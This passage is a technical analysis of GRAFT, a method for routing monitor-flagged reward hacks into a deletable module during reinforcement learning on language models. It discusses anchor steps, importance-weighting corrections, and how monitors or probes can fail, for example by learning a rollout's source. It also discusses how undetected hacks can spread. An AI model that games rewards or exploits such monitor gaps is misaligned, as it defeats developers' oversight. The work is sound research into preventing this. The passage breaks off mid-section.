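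GRAFT also differs from imitation learning because the kept module learns from rewards, not from an expert's choices. Deleting the removable module changes the text that the kept module has to continue, which is the problem DAgger addresses. It also changes the computation, because the kept module no longer has the other module's output to work with. Anchor steps prepare the kept module for both changes, while using the ablated model's rollouts to update the full model would prepare it only for the change in text.

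One experiment has applied the idea behind DAgger to reinforcement learning on language models. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a wrong hint in the prompt, then tried to remove the habit. Their method, PEARL, saves answers from the cheating model, cuts them off at random points and has the model in training finish them. It mixes these with answers written from the beginning. The cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B abandoned a right answer for the hinted one 70.3% of the time. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 6.3%, and PEARL to 1.7%.

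With the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO worked only after some supervised training. It then reached 1.2%, slightly better than PEARL's 1.4%, but its accuracy on questions without hints was 9 points lower.

This result favours a mixture over rollouts from the ablated model alone, because the models benefited from practising on beginnings they would not have written themselves. With a removable module, the equivalent would be for the full model to start an answer and the ablated model to finish it. But He and colleagues used a reward that did not favour cheating. In an environment that rewards hacks, the same procedure could teach the ablated model to complete them.

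### Why it should not write all the rollouts

If the ablated model generates every rollout and receives every update, GRAFT becomes ordinary GRPO on the kept module. The monitor still flags hacks, but there is no separate module to receive the updates from them. Ignoring the flags led to trivial tests on most rollouts in Countdown-Code. Dropping flagged rollouts and penalising them both led to high rates of undetected hacking in the toy environments.

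An undetected hack also does more lasting damage when the ablated model receives the update. Suppose the log-odds of a hack start at −4, a rate of 1.8%, and training raises them by 4, to a rate of 50%. If the full model receives the updates and its two modules learn equally, each contributes 2, so deleting the removable module lowers the rate to 12%. If the ablated model receives the updates, the kept module contributes all 4, and the deployed model's rate stays at 50%.

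Hacks that enter the ablated model in this way can also multiply during reinforcement learning, because a hack that earns a reward in one anchor step appears more often in later ones. Ward and colleagues contrast this with supervised training, where the examples are fixed in advance. They trained Qwen3-32B on existing coding transcripts and used a random 1% of the unlabelled transcripts for anchor steps, even though about 44% of those transcripts contained hacks. When a prompt explicitly asked the finished model to hack, it never did, whereas the untrained model hacked on roughly 30% of tasks.

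Using few anchor steps slows this growth but does not stop it. With one ablated rollout for every 16 from the full model, anchor steps make up one-seventeenth of the batch. If they were the only influence on the ablated model's hacking, the model would take about 17 times as many steps to reach a given hacking rate as it would with a batch made up entirely of anchor steps.

#### What a penalty changes

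If no hack-free tasks are available, developers can penalise flagged hacks in the anchor steps. Ward and colleagues did this in the toy environments, where SmolLM2-135M was too weak for them to find tasks clearly different from the originals but similar enough to help. This makes the reward depend on the monitor again, but only for rollouts from the ablated model.

The object_qa environment, which rewards unnecessary intensifiers, shows the effect. Suppose the ablated model writes eight correct answers about the colour of a banana. One contains "actually", which the monitor flags, and another contains "indeed", which the monitor misses. The other six have no intensifier.

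| Answers in the group | Plain | "Indeed" | "Actually" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 plain, 1 "indeed", 1 "actually", no penalty | −0.58 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| The same answers, penalty of 2 | +0.35 | +0.51 | −2.64 |
| 7 plain, 1 "indeed", penalty of 2 | −0.38 | +2.65 | none |

While flagged hacks still appear, the penalty lowers the average reward, which helps plain answers, though "indeed" still gets the larger advantage. Once the flagged hacks disappear, the penalty no longer applies, and training again favours "indeed" over plain answers.

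GRAFT avoided this switch to undetected hacks in all six toy environments, even though a fifth of its rollouts came from penalised anchor steps. A model trained entirely with a penalty did switch, so the full model's rollouts must have affected what the ablated model learned.

### How anchor steps work

In each round, the ablated model answers a separate set of prompts, and GRPO computes the advantages in the usual way. The resulting gradient goes to the kept module, together with the gradient from the full model's unflagged rollouts:

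$$g_{\text{kept}} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y\,\sim\,\text{full}} \big(1-M(y)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{kept}}}\ell_{\text{full}}(y) \;+\; \sum_{y\,\sim\,\text{ablated}} \nabla_{\theta_{\text{kept}}}\ell_{\text{abl}}(y)\right]$$

The two losses use the full and ablated models' probabilities respectively, and $N$ now counts both kinds of rollout.

Ward and colleagues used different mixtures for their two models:

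| | Qwen3-8B | SmolLM2-135M |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's rollouts per round | 1,024 | 512 |
| Ablated model's rollouts per round | 64 | 128 |
| Ratio | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 16 | 32 |
| Anchor prompts per round | 4 | 4 |
| Anchor tasks | Medium and hard LeetCode problems, with no way to hack | The target tasks, with a penalty of 2 for flagged hacks |

The LeetCode anchor tasks keep the ablated model working without exposing it to hacks, but they teach a different skill from the arithmetic puzzles. The penalised anchor tasks let the ablated model practise the intended task directly, but they rely on the monitor.

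#### Why each group should have a single source

GRAFT never puts the full and ablated models' answers in the same group. If it did, the full model's hacks would count against the ablated model's honest attempts. Suppose the full model writes five trivial tests, one right answer and two wrong ones, while the ablated model writes three right answers and five wrong ones. Within its own group, the ablated model's advantages add up to zero. In a combined group with GRPO's ordinary baseline, each of its right answers would get an advantage of +0.88 and each wrong one −1.13, for a total of about −3. On balance, the update would push the ablated model away from its answers because the full model got more reward by hacking.

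GRAFT's changed baseline, which leaves out flagged answers, would remove most of this effect, but not the part caused by undetected hacks. PEARL also computes advantages separately for each starting point, but its purpose there is to keep what the model learns from easier prompts from outweighing what it learns from harder ones.

#### The opposite mixture in pretraining

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) use a similar mixture the other way round. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed the method at AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, and describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They train a language model from scratch with a separate module for each sensitive subject, such as virology. On general text, they usually leave the modules off, but with a set probability they switch on one at random, so that the model learns to handle general text either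 way. This probability was 50% in an experiment with children's stories and 20% in a larger one with real scientific and technical text. Setting it too high made the model worse, because the modules interfered with its learning.

GRAM's core model gets 50% to 80% of its general training with every module off, whereas GRAFT's ablated model generates only 6% to 20% of the rollouts. GRAM can train with its modules off more often because its training text is labelled, and its general text is not supposed to contain anything that belongs in a module.

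When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data, they trained on the unlabelled half with all the modules on, so that the right module could still learn from it. GRAM then removed the sensitive knowledge much better than filtering did. GRAFT similarly keeps the removable module on when it processes rollouts from a hackable environment, because they may contain unlabelled hacks. It switches the module off only for tasks that developers trust or tasks with a penalty.

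### What happens without anchor steps

In Countdown-Code, anchor steps made little difference. The deployed model's task performance was 77.8% without them and 79.2% with them, and this 1.4-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of 1.1. Hacking was lower without anchor steps (0.4% compared with 1.6%). That gap is about twice its standard error, but the result without anchor steps comes from only three seeds, so the difference could be chance.

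In the toy environments, by contrast, leaving out anchor steps made task performance collapse in two of the six and fall below its starting level in another. On average, the hack rate stayed about as low as with anchor steps. Anchor steps therefore seem to matter more for keeping the deployed model useful than for removing hacks. But a model whose answers have broken down may also be unable to hack, so the low rate is weaker evidence in the environments where performance collapsed.

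#### How the ablated model can become worse than the starting model

Deleting a module that holds useful skills can take the model back to where it started. The model ends up worse than that only if the kept module has learned something that is harmful on its own.

This is possible because the full model's reward depends only on the modules' combined output. In the earlier log-odds example, the kept module contributed $k = 1$ and the removable module $r = 1$, and deletion lowered the rate of honest answers from 88% to 73%. The full model would do equally well with $k = -2$ and $r = 4$, but deletion would then lower the rate to 12%, below the 50% rate before training. This could happen if the removable module overdoes something, such as the length of an answer, and the kept module learns to counteract it. The kept module would continue to make that correction after the removable module was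 deleted.

Anchor steps prevent this by scoring the model on $k$ alone. Ward and colleagues did not examine whether the modules counteracted each other in the environments that failed.

It is also unclear why Countdown-Code did not have the problem. The toy runs lasted between 500 and 2,000 steps, compared with 200 for Qwen3-8B. This difference fits Ward and colleagues' suspicion that anchor steps become essential in longer training. But the toy experiments also used a much smaller model, a higher learning rate and different tasks, and no experiment varied these separately.

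Removing the anchor steps from the toy experiments removed both the ablated model's practice on its own answers and the penalty for flagged hacks. A run with anchor steps on the same tasks but no penalty would show how much the practice alone contributes, though it might also teach the ablated model to hack.

### Where the gains come from

Anchor steps are training in their own right, so some of GRAFT's improvement could come from them and not from the full model's rollouts.

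#### Hack-free prompts as anchors in the toy environments

In a separate experiment, Ward and colleagues used the hack-free half of the toy prompts for the anchor steps, without a penalty, and varied the ratio of full-model to ablated-model rollouts. Even at 16 to 1, the deployed model did not hack at all and still improved at the task. Models trained with a reward penalty kept hacking in five of the six environments, even when half of their rollouts came from the hack-free prompts.

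The experiment shows that the deployed model can avoid learning to hack while the full model generates many hacks. It is weaker evidence about how the deployed model learned the task. Ward and colleagues warn that the anchor prompts may explain the improvement, since training on those prompts alone often led to better task performance. But they also note that GRAFT needed fewer anchor rollouts to reach its final performance. This suggests that the full model's rollouts contributed, but it does not show how much.

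#### Training on the anchor problems alone

For Qwen3-8B, Ward and colleagues trained a comparison model only on the hack-free LeetCode problems. It improved only slightly on the arithmetic puzzles but beat GRAFT on both other coding benchmarks.

| | HumanEval: task score | HumanEval: hacks | LeetCode: task score | LeetCode: hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.5% | 1.4% | 28.7% | 11.5% |
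| GRAFT, ablated model | 68.9% | 1.2% | 31.3% | 9.9% |
| Anchor problems only | 75.1% | 0.7% | 46.4% | 8.8% |

The result on LeetCode is unsurprising because the comparison model trained on that kind of problem. HumanEval also consists of short Python functions to write, so it is closer to LeetCode than to arithmetic. The table therefore does not show that training on anchor problems alone teaches the target task better.

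GRAFT's gain of 8.4 points on HumanEval is hard to interpret because its training used both arithmetic puzzles and LeetCode problems, and either could have produced the gain. HumanEval scores for GRAFT without anchor steps would help separate the two effects, but Ward and colleagues did not report them.

On LeetCode, GRAFT gained only 2.6 points with 64 anchor rollouts per round, compared with 17.7 for training on LeetCode alone. So the anchor steps may have been too few to teach much, even on their own task. That would fit the Countdown-Code results, where GRAFT did almost as well without them.

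The gains therefore seem to come from different sources in the two sets of experiments. In Countdown-Code, the full model's rollouts account for most of the improvement. In the toy environments, the anchor steps may account for much of it, because they use the target tasks and performance sometimes collapses without them. A fair test would train a model on the same number of anchor rollouts as GRAFT, with none from the full model. For SmolLM2-135M, this would mean 128 penalised rollouts per round. Ward and colleagues' penalty runs don't settle the question, because they penalised flagged hacks in every rollout.

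### When the source of a rollout gives away its label

Mixing rollouts from two models creates another risk. If most of the hacks come from one model and most of the honest answers from the other, a hack detector may instead learn to recognise which model wrote a rollout.

This happened in the steering-vector experiment described earlier, where a teacher supplied the inserted hacks and the model in training wrote all the honest answers. Even routing by a random direction in the model's activations reduced the deployed model's hacking from 32.3% to 9.4% of test prompts. When the model wrote all the answers itself, none of the directions found without labels reliably separated hacks from honest answers.

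Adding the same number of honest answers from the teacher would have made the source less informative. Lie detectors often fail on new kinds of lies, and Anthropic has investigated a similar explanation for this, that detectors learn the wrong features when they are trained on lies the model did not write.

#### Could this happen with full and ablated rollouts?

The monitor could not make this mistake in Countdown-Code. It applies a fixed rule to the text of the test file, and it sorts only the full model's answers, because GRAFT routes no other rollouts.

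A trained monitor would be more vulnerable. Suppose developers train a probe on the model's activations, using hacks from the full model and honest answers from the ablated one because each model produces plenty of one kind. The removable module adds its output to the activations at every layer, so the probe could separate the two sets perfectly by detecting whether the module is on. During training, the module is on for every rollout that needs routing. The probe might then flag all of them, and the kept module would learn nothing from the target task.

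A language model judge that reads only the text could make a subtler version of this mistake. If the full model had developed a distinctive style, such as longer explanations, the judge might flag that style even in honest answers. The removable module would then absorb honest behaviour, which would be lost when the developers deleted the module.

To avoid this, developers should take both hacks and honest answers from the full model when they train a monitor. If the monitor reads activations, they should also record all activations with the removable module on. They can then test the monitor on both models' honest answers to the same prompts. If it flags the full model's honest answers more often than the ablated model's, it has probably learned something about which model wrote them.

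#### Could the modules themselves learn the source?

The modules could also specialise by task or by which model generated the answers. In the Countdown-Code experiment, the full model generated all the arithmetic answers and the ablated model generated all the LeetCode answers. The removable module therefore trained only on arithmetic, and it could in principle have specialised in arithmetic instead of hacking.

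The evidence suggests it mostly did not. Deleting the module removed the hacks but left most of the gain in arithmetic. The module also made the full model hack more on LeetCode problems, which it had never trained on. When Ward and colleagues turned off routing, the deployed model still hacked in about 22% of rollouts. If that control kept the anchor steps, as its name suggests, dividing the rollouts between two models was not enough to separate hacks from honest behaviour.

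A related risk is that the kept module could learn to behave differently depending on whether the removable module is on, because its inputs differ in the two cases. If it hacks only when the removable module is on, deleting that module solves the problem. But with hack-free anchor tasks, the ablated model never trains on prompts where hacking earns reward, so good behaviour in the anchor steps does not guarantee good behaviour on those prompts. Developers would have to test the ablated model on hackable prompts directly. When Ward and colleagues did this in Countdown-Code, it hacked on 1.6% of rollouts, but they could count every hack only because they had a complete check, which the monitor lacked.

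## Sampling from one model and updating the other

GRAFT collects many more rollouts from the full model than from the ablated one, so a developer might want to reuse the full model's rollouts. Running those answers through the ablated model would update the deployed version without generating new rollouts. Doing the reverse, updating the full model on answers from the ablated model, would train the removable module while keeping most hacks out of the rollouts.

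Both combinations are off-policy and need importance weights. Nobody seems to have published a test of either with a removable module, so the case for or against them rests on arithmetic and on experiments with other kinds of mismatch.

### The weighted policy gradient

The policy gradient averages over the updated policy's own answers. If another model wrote the answers, multiplying and dividing by its probabilities turns this into an average over the answers that are available:

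$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_U(y \mid x)\, A\, \nabla \log \pi_U(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\big[\, w(y)\, A\, \nabla \log \pi_U(y \mid x) \,\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi_U(y \mid x)}{\pi_S(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the sampling policy and $\pi_U$ is the updated policy. An answer gets a weight of one half if the sampling policy is twice as likely to generate it as the updated policy. The routing weight multiplies this expression, as in on-policy training.

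The formula is exact only if the sampling policy gives a nonzero probability to every answer that contributes to the original sum. This is called the support condition. Language models give every token some probability, so the condition normally holds in theory, but sampling settings can break it. Ward and colleagues sampled each of SmolLM2-135M's tokens from the 50 most likely. With that setting, a token outside the full model's top 50 would never appear in its rollouts, even if the ablated model gave it a high probability.

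In practice the condition is also too weak to help much. An answer with a probability of one in a million satisfies it but will almost never turn up in a batch.

### How much the full model's rollouts are worth

Suppose the full model hacks on 95% of rollouts and the ablated model on 2%. Suppose also that they agree within each class, so that their honest answers have the same distribution, and so do their hacks. To update the ablated model on the full model's rollouts, the weights are

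$$w_{\text{honest}} = \frac{0.98}{0.05} = 19.6, \qquad w_{\text{hack}} = \frac{0.02}{0.95} = 0.021$$

The average weight is 1, as it should be, but a few rollouts carry nearly all of it. The effective sample size measures this loss. It estimates how many of the updated policy's own rollouts would give an equally precise result:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}[w^2]}$$

For 16 rollouts, it is 16 / 19.2, or about 0.8. The full model's 16 answers are therefore worth less than one answer from the ablated model. The loss depends on how often the full model hacks:

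| Full model's hack rate | Weight of an honest answer | Weight of a hack | Effective size of 16 rollouts | Honest signal left if weights are capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1.6 | 0.05 | 10.3 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.04 | 8.3 | 100% |
| 80% | 4.9 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 41% |
| 95% | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 10% |
| 99% | 98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2% |

The effective size of a group is close to the number of honest answers in it, because the weights give the hacks almost no influence on the update. At a hack rate of 95%, a group of 16 has a 44% chance of containing no honest answer.

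The first row, which matches the highest rate of trivial tests in Countdown-Code, is more encouraging. Still assuming agreement within each class, the 1,024 rollouts in a round would be equivalent to about 660 from the ablated model, or ten times the 64 that GRAFT collects for anchor steps, so reusing them could help in an environment like Countdown-Code. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumption of agreement, as the next part explains.

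#### The opposite direction

If the ablated model writes the answers and the full model receives the update, a hack has a weight of 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5 and an honest answer has a weight of 0.05. A group of 16 answers contains no hack about 72% of the time, so the removable module would learn almost nothing from most groups, then receive a very large update from a single hack. The effective size of the group is about 0.4.

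The problem gets worse if the ablated model improves. At a hack rate of 0.1%, about 98% of groups contain no hack, and each hack that appears has a weight of 950.

Importance weights only rescale samples already in the batch, so they cannot add a behaviour that the sampling policy never produced, however likely that behaviour is under the updated policy.

#### A measured case of missing behaviour

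Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, saw a failure of this kind with an outdated sampler. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary Countdown puzzles for 40 steps, using answers written by a copy that kept the starting parameters. In one set of runs they weighted and clipped the updates, but two of the three models still ended up less accurate than before training.

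In the collapsed models, about 90% of the measured change was on tokens that the old copy would have chosen less than 0.1% of the time. The usual comparison, made on the old copy's answers, showed nothing wrong. Someone who updates the ablated model on the full model's rollouts could miss a failure in the same way unless they check the ablated model's own answers.

### Whole answers or single tokens

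A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the weight is a product too:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_U(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Sequence-level correction multiplies the gradient of the whole answer by $w(y)$, while token-level correction multiplies each token's gradient by only its own $w_t$.

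Only the first is exact, but it becomes unusable when small differences add up across tokens. Li and colleagues show that if the log of the ratio is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ under the sampling policy, the effective share of the sample is $e^{2\mu}$. For an answer of $T$ independent tokens, each with mean $\mu$, the share is $e^{2\mu T}$. Suppose the full and ablated models differ slightly even on honest answers, with $\mu = -0.001$ per token. Over 500 tokens, this cuts the effective size to 37%, so the 660 rollouts in the Countdown-Code estimate fall to about 240. With $\mu = -0.01$, the effective size for the whole round is less than one rollout. Ward and colleagues did not report how far the two versions differ on honest answers, but anyone with stored rollouts could measure it by running them through the ablated model.

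Token-level weights avoid this collapse by correcting only part of the mismatch. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that they correct for how the next token is chosen but not for the distribution of the text before it.

Suppose the choice between hacking and solving the puzzle depends on one early token, and the two versions agree on everything afterwards. That token then has a weight of 19.6 in an honest answer and 0.021 in a hack, and every other token has a weight of 1. The 95% of rollouts that are hacks would therefore train the ablated model at full weight to finish a hack, although the exact weights would cut their influence to 2%. Routing would block this training for the hacks that the monitor flags, but not for the others.

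*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a related upper bound. If developers ignore the mismatch altogether, the error in the gradient can grow at most with the square of the answer's length. Actual errors may be much smaller.

### Two ratios that need to stay separate

Putting the full model's probabilities in the denominator of GRPO's probability ratio works very badly when the gap between the two models is large. A developer might try this to handle the mismatch because GRPO already contains the ratio.

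GRPO's clipping assumes that the ratio starts close to 1. At the token where the answer becomes honest or a hack, the ratio would start at 19.6 or 0.021, far outside the range from 0.8 to 1.28 that GRAFT uses for Qwen3-8B. The formula then gives:

| Rollout | Starting ratio | If the advantage is positive | If the advantage is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 19.6 | No update | Update with weight 19.6 |
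| Hack | 0.021 | Update with weight 0.021 | No update |

Clipping handles the high ratio of an honest answer as if training had already made that answer much more likely. A correct honest answer therefore contributes no gradient at this token, while an incorrect one pushes the ablated model away from honest attempts with nearly twenty times the normal weight. Some training software also drops a token with a negative advantage once its ratio exceeds 3. That would prevent the large push, but then no honest answer would contribute any gradient at this token.

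Decoupled PPO, introduced by Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman in 2022, keeps the two jobs apart. For the ablated model, it would use

$$c_t \cdot \min\big(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big), \qquad c_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{abl, old}}}{\pi_{\text{full, old}}}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{abl}, \theta}}{\pi_{\text{abl, old}}}$$

The correction ratio $c_t$ accounts for sampling the token from the full model. PPO's ratio $\rho_t$ starts at 1 and measures only how far the ablated model has moved since then. The algorithm treats $c_t$ as a constant when differentiating. The correction removes the imbalance in the table, but $c_t$ can still be very large, and it does not correct the distribution of the earlier text.

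#### What happens when the correction is missing

Even tiny differences between the probabilities computed by the generating and training programs can harm training. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, compared a standard generating program with one they built to match the training program's probabilities exactly. With the standard program and no correction, the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B began to get worse after 280 steps, and its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the exact program, the reward reached 0.753.

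They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and tried both choices of denominator. Reward collapsed to almost zero with the training program's probabilities and no separate correction, and fell to about 0.4 with the generating program's probabilities. It stayed near 0.93 in the run with matching programs.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect when an older copy of the model generated the answers. Qwen3-0.6B solved none of the test puzzles when they measured PPO's ratio from the start of each batch and did not correct for the older copy, compared with 46.5% after on-policy training.

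### Methods for controlling extreme weights

Several methods keep importance weights from growing too large. They all reduce noise but add some bias, and that bias can be much more harmful when the difference between the sampling model and the updated model comes from a removable module.

#### Capping the weights

Truncated importance sampling replaces each weight $w$ with

$$\min(w, C)$$

where $C$ is a fixed limit, often 2. In the example, this lowers an honest answer's weight from 19.6 to 2, leaving about a tenth of the intended honest signal. The hacks keep their full weight of 0.021, because it is below the limit. Together they now account for 17% of the total weight instead of 2%, as if the ablated model hacked eight times as often as it does.

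The idea is an old one. In 2018, Espeholt and colleagues used it in V-trace, part of a system called IMPALA in which many machines generated experience with slightly outdated copies of a policy. V-trace estimates the value of each situation, meaning the reward that the policy can expect from there:

$$v_t = V_t + \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t} \Big( \prod_{i=t}^{s-1} \min(w_i, \bar c) \Big) \min(w_s, \bar\rho)\, \delta_s$$

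Here $V_t$ is the current estimate, $\delta_s$ is its prediction error at step $s$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The limit $\bar\rho$ introduces the bias, because the values then describe a policy between the sampling policy and the updated one. The limit $\bar c$ controls how strongly later errors affect earlier estimates. GRPO does not estimate values, so only the capped weight applies to it.

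Results with language models are mixed. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems, accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps. Of the weighting schemes they tried, only token-level capping prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed it but made it more severe. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch*, capping the weights at 2 raised one model's average score on five maths benchmarks only from 31.0% to 31.4%, while uncapped weights gave 32.5%.

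#### Discarding extreme tokens or answers

Masking removes a token or an answer if its weight is too extreme:

$$w \cdot \mathbf{1}[\alpha \le w \le \beta]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Masking makes sense when extreme ratios are numerical errors. IcePop, a two-sided mask, scored 34.2% on the same five benchmarks, clearly better than capping.

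With a removable module, the answers with extreme ratios matter most. If the upper limit $\beta$ is below 19.6, masking whole answers discards every honest one. Some versions have only this upper limit, so they would keep the hacks and train the ablated model only on those.

Zhong and colleagues got their best results by capping the weight of each token and also rejecting whole answers whose total mismatch was too high. This combination closely tracked the run with matching programs. One of their two measures of mismatch sums $(c_t - 1) - \log c_t$ over the tokens of an answer. In the example with a single deciding token, an honest answer scores 15.6 and a hack scores 2.9. A threshold between the two would reject the honest answers and keep the hacks.

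#### Adjusting the cap to the model's confidence

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces calibrated importance sampling, which sets a different limit for each token:

$$\min\big(w_t,\; 1 + \lambda(1 - p_t)\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the training program's probability for the token, and $\lambda$ is 2.3 by default. The method also keeps $1 - p_t$ at or above 0.005 so that it does not react to rounding errors. The reasoning is that numerical noise shifts a token's log-odds by about the same amount whether or not the model is confident. That shift changes the ratio much less for a confident token, so a large ratio there is less likely to be noise and gets a tighter limit. The bias comes from what the limit cuts off.

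The method had the highest average on all three models tested. On one model, it reached 34.8%, compared with 31.0% without correction, although its lead over IcePop on several individual benchmarks was smaller than the variation between seeds.

Confidence has the opposite meaning in the removable-module example. The ablated model gives the honest token a probability of 98%, so the limit is 1 + 2.3 × 0.02, or about 1.05. This limit leaves roughly a twentieth of the intended honest signal, half as much as a fixed limit of 2 would leave. The method would treat the main difference between the two versions of the model as a numerical fault.

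#### Rejecting samples within a budget

*Jackpot* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger gap between the two models than the other studies did. It used a small model's answers to train a bigger one, since generating answers often accounts for about 80% of training costs.

Classical rejection sampling can turn one model's samples into exact samples from another, but it has to reject so often that almost nothing is left. Jackpot uses a milder rule. It keeps each token with probability

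$$a = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi_U}{\lambda\, \pi_S}\right)$$

and leaves the rejected ones out of the update. A larger $\lambda$ brings the kept tokens closer to the updated policy's distribution but rejects more of them. Chen and colleagues prove that no other rule with the same acceptance rate gets closer, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. Jackpot then reweights the kept tokens and caps those weights, which brings back some of the bias described above.

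With Qwen3-1.7B-Base writing the answers for Qwen3-8B-Base, the results were as follows:

| Training method | MATH-500 | AMC12 |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 79.5% | 53.3% |
| Capped weights | 76.5% | 37.2% |
| Jackpot | 82.7% | 54.4% |

So a model can learn well from answers written by a considerably different one, though training could still diverge after about 300 updates. Jackpot also made little difference when the gap between the two models was small enough for capping or ordinary clipping to handle.

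Jackpot suits a removable module less well than these scores suggest. In the example, with the default $\lambda$ of 1, it would keep every honest token at the point of decision and 2.1% of the hacking ones. The overall acceptance rate would be 7%, whereas it stayed above 90% in simulations by Chen and colleagues. Rejecting hacks adds no honest answers, so the group of 16 would still contain only 0.8 on average. Jackpot also keeps the rest of an answer after it rejects a token, so the remaining tokens of a hack would stay in training.

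A more serious problem is that Jackpot also trains the sampling model, partly by making it imitate the updated one, which keeps the gap between them from widening. If the full model learned to imitate the ablated model, it would stop hacking, and the removable module would lose the behaviour it is supposed to collect.

### Why these gaps are different

Apart from Jackpot's main experiment, these results come from gaps caused by numerical precision, compressed models or outdated parameters. These gaps are usually small at any one token. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a compressed sampler's log probabilities differed from the trainer's by about 0.02 per token. By contrast, the log ratio at the deciding token in the example is 3 for an honest answer and −3.9 for a hack.

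Over a long answer, the compressed sampler's small differences added up to about 8.9, more than the entire gap in the example. Yet with a method that subtracts the average gradient caused by the mismatch, the trained model matched the 46.5% accuracy of on-policy training. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it does. Compression errors seem to have little to do with whether an answer earns a reward, whereas the gap from a removable module separates hacks from honest answers.

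An outdated sampler is a closer comparison because its gap from the trained model also grows during training. With an outdated sampler, the method that worked well for compression left the model at 12.2% accuracy, and adding capped importance weights raised this to 32.0%. On Qwen3-1.7B, capped weights without the subtraction kept the model close to on-policy training until step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half of the batch. The model then diverged from on-policy training, and by step 40 it solved 0.5% of the test puzzles, down from 33.4% before training.

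Li and colleagues solved most of this problem by copying the latest parameters to the sampler whenever the effective size fell below half. Each run needed this only once in 40 steps. Average accuracy reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training.

Copying parameters cannot close the gap that a removable module creates. Only switching the module off during sampling can do that, and it turns the update into an anchor step. The threshold of one half could still be a useful warning. If the ablated model hacks on 2% of rollouts, the effective sample size falls below half once the full model hacks on about 52%, or at a lower rate if the two models also differ in other ways.

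### Drawing rollouts from both models

A mixture of rollouts puts a limit on the weights without cutting anything off. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the rollouts comes from the ablated model and the rest from the full model. Developers can treat the whole batch as coming from one combined sampling policy:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{abl}}(y)}{\alpha\, \pi_{\text{abl}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\, \pi_{\text{full}}(y)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

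If half of the batch comes from each model, no weight can exceed 2. In the example, an honest answer has a weight of 1.9, and 16 rollouts have an effective sample size of 8.6.

Most of this improvement over 0.8 comes from the eight rollouts from the ablated model, which would be worth 8 on their own. The eight from the full model add only about 0.6, and to use them developers would have to compute the probability of every rollout under both versions. When the full model hacks this often, it is simpler to update the ablated model only on its own answers, as anchor steps do. At a hack rate of 38%, the same calculation gives 13.3, so the full model's eight rollouts add about 5.3 and the extra computation may be worthwhile.

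### The closest experiments

*Nested-ReFT* (Heuillet, Cui and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to sampling from the ablated model and updating the full one. To save computation, it generates rollouts with some of the model's layers switched off, then updates the complete model. It picks which layers to switch off at random for each batch, but always keeps those near the beginning and end.

They tried three kinds of weight: the exact ratio, a constant 1 that ignores the mismatch, and a version based on an older method, Retrace, which caps the ratio at 1 and multiplies it by a constant. They report that generating answers with a reduced version of the model was faster, and that the model trained on those answers performed as well on maths benchmarks as one trained the ordinary way.

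But the skipped layers have no special role, and the reduced model still attempts the same problems, whereas training deliberately concentrates one behaviour in a removable module. With the ratio capped at 1, a hack written by the ablated model would get a weight of 1, about 2% of the correct 47.5. The convergence proof of Heuillet and colleagues also assumes bounded weights and enough exploration by the reduced models, and the example doesn't meet the second condition if the ablated model almost never hacks.

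Another related method is recontextualization, which changes the prompt instead of the network. As Ward and colleagues describe it, the model answers the ordinary prompt, and the update treats those answers as responses to a prompt that permits or requests hacking. Recontextualization therefore also samples from a version of the model that is less inclined to hack than the one it updates. Inoculation prompting uses the altered prompt for both sampling and updating. Ward and colleagues did not include recontextualization in their comparisons.

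The experiment with Qwen3-32B shows that routing itself can work on text that neither the full model nor the ablated one produced, since stronger language models had written all the coding transcripts. But the experiment used supervised training, which does not need importance weights because it does not try to estimate how much reward the model's own answers would earn.

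## What the choice does to misbehaviour the monitor misses

Routing keeps flagged hacks out of the kept module, but an undetected hack updates both modules. It also earns the full reward, so training should make it more common in the ablated model. In most of GRAFT's experiments this did not happen. Ward and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, one for each factor in this rough expression:

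$$\text{learning in the kept module} \;\approx\; \text{frequency of undetected hacks} \times \text{size of each update} \times \text{kept module's share}$$

Detected hacks may crowd undetected ones out of the rollouts. Or the removable module may already make undetected hacks likely, so that each one causes only a small update, or it may take most of each update. The first effect depends on which model generates the rollouts, while the other two depend on which model the algorithm updates.

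### How a removable module could limit undetected hacks

#### Crowding out

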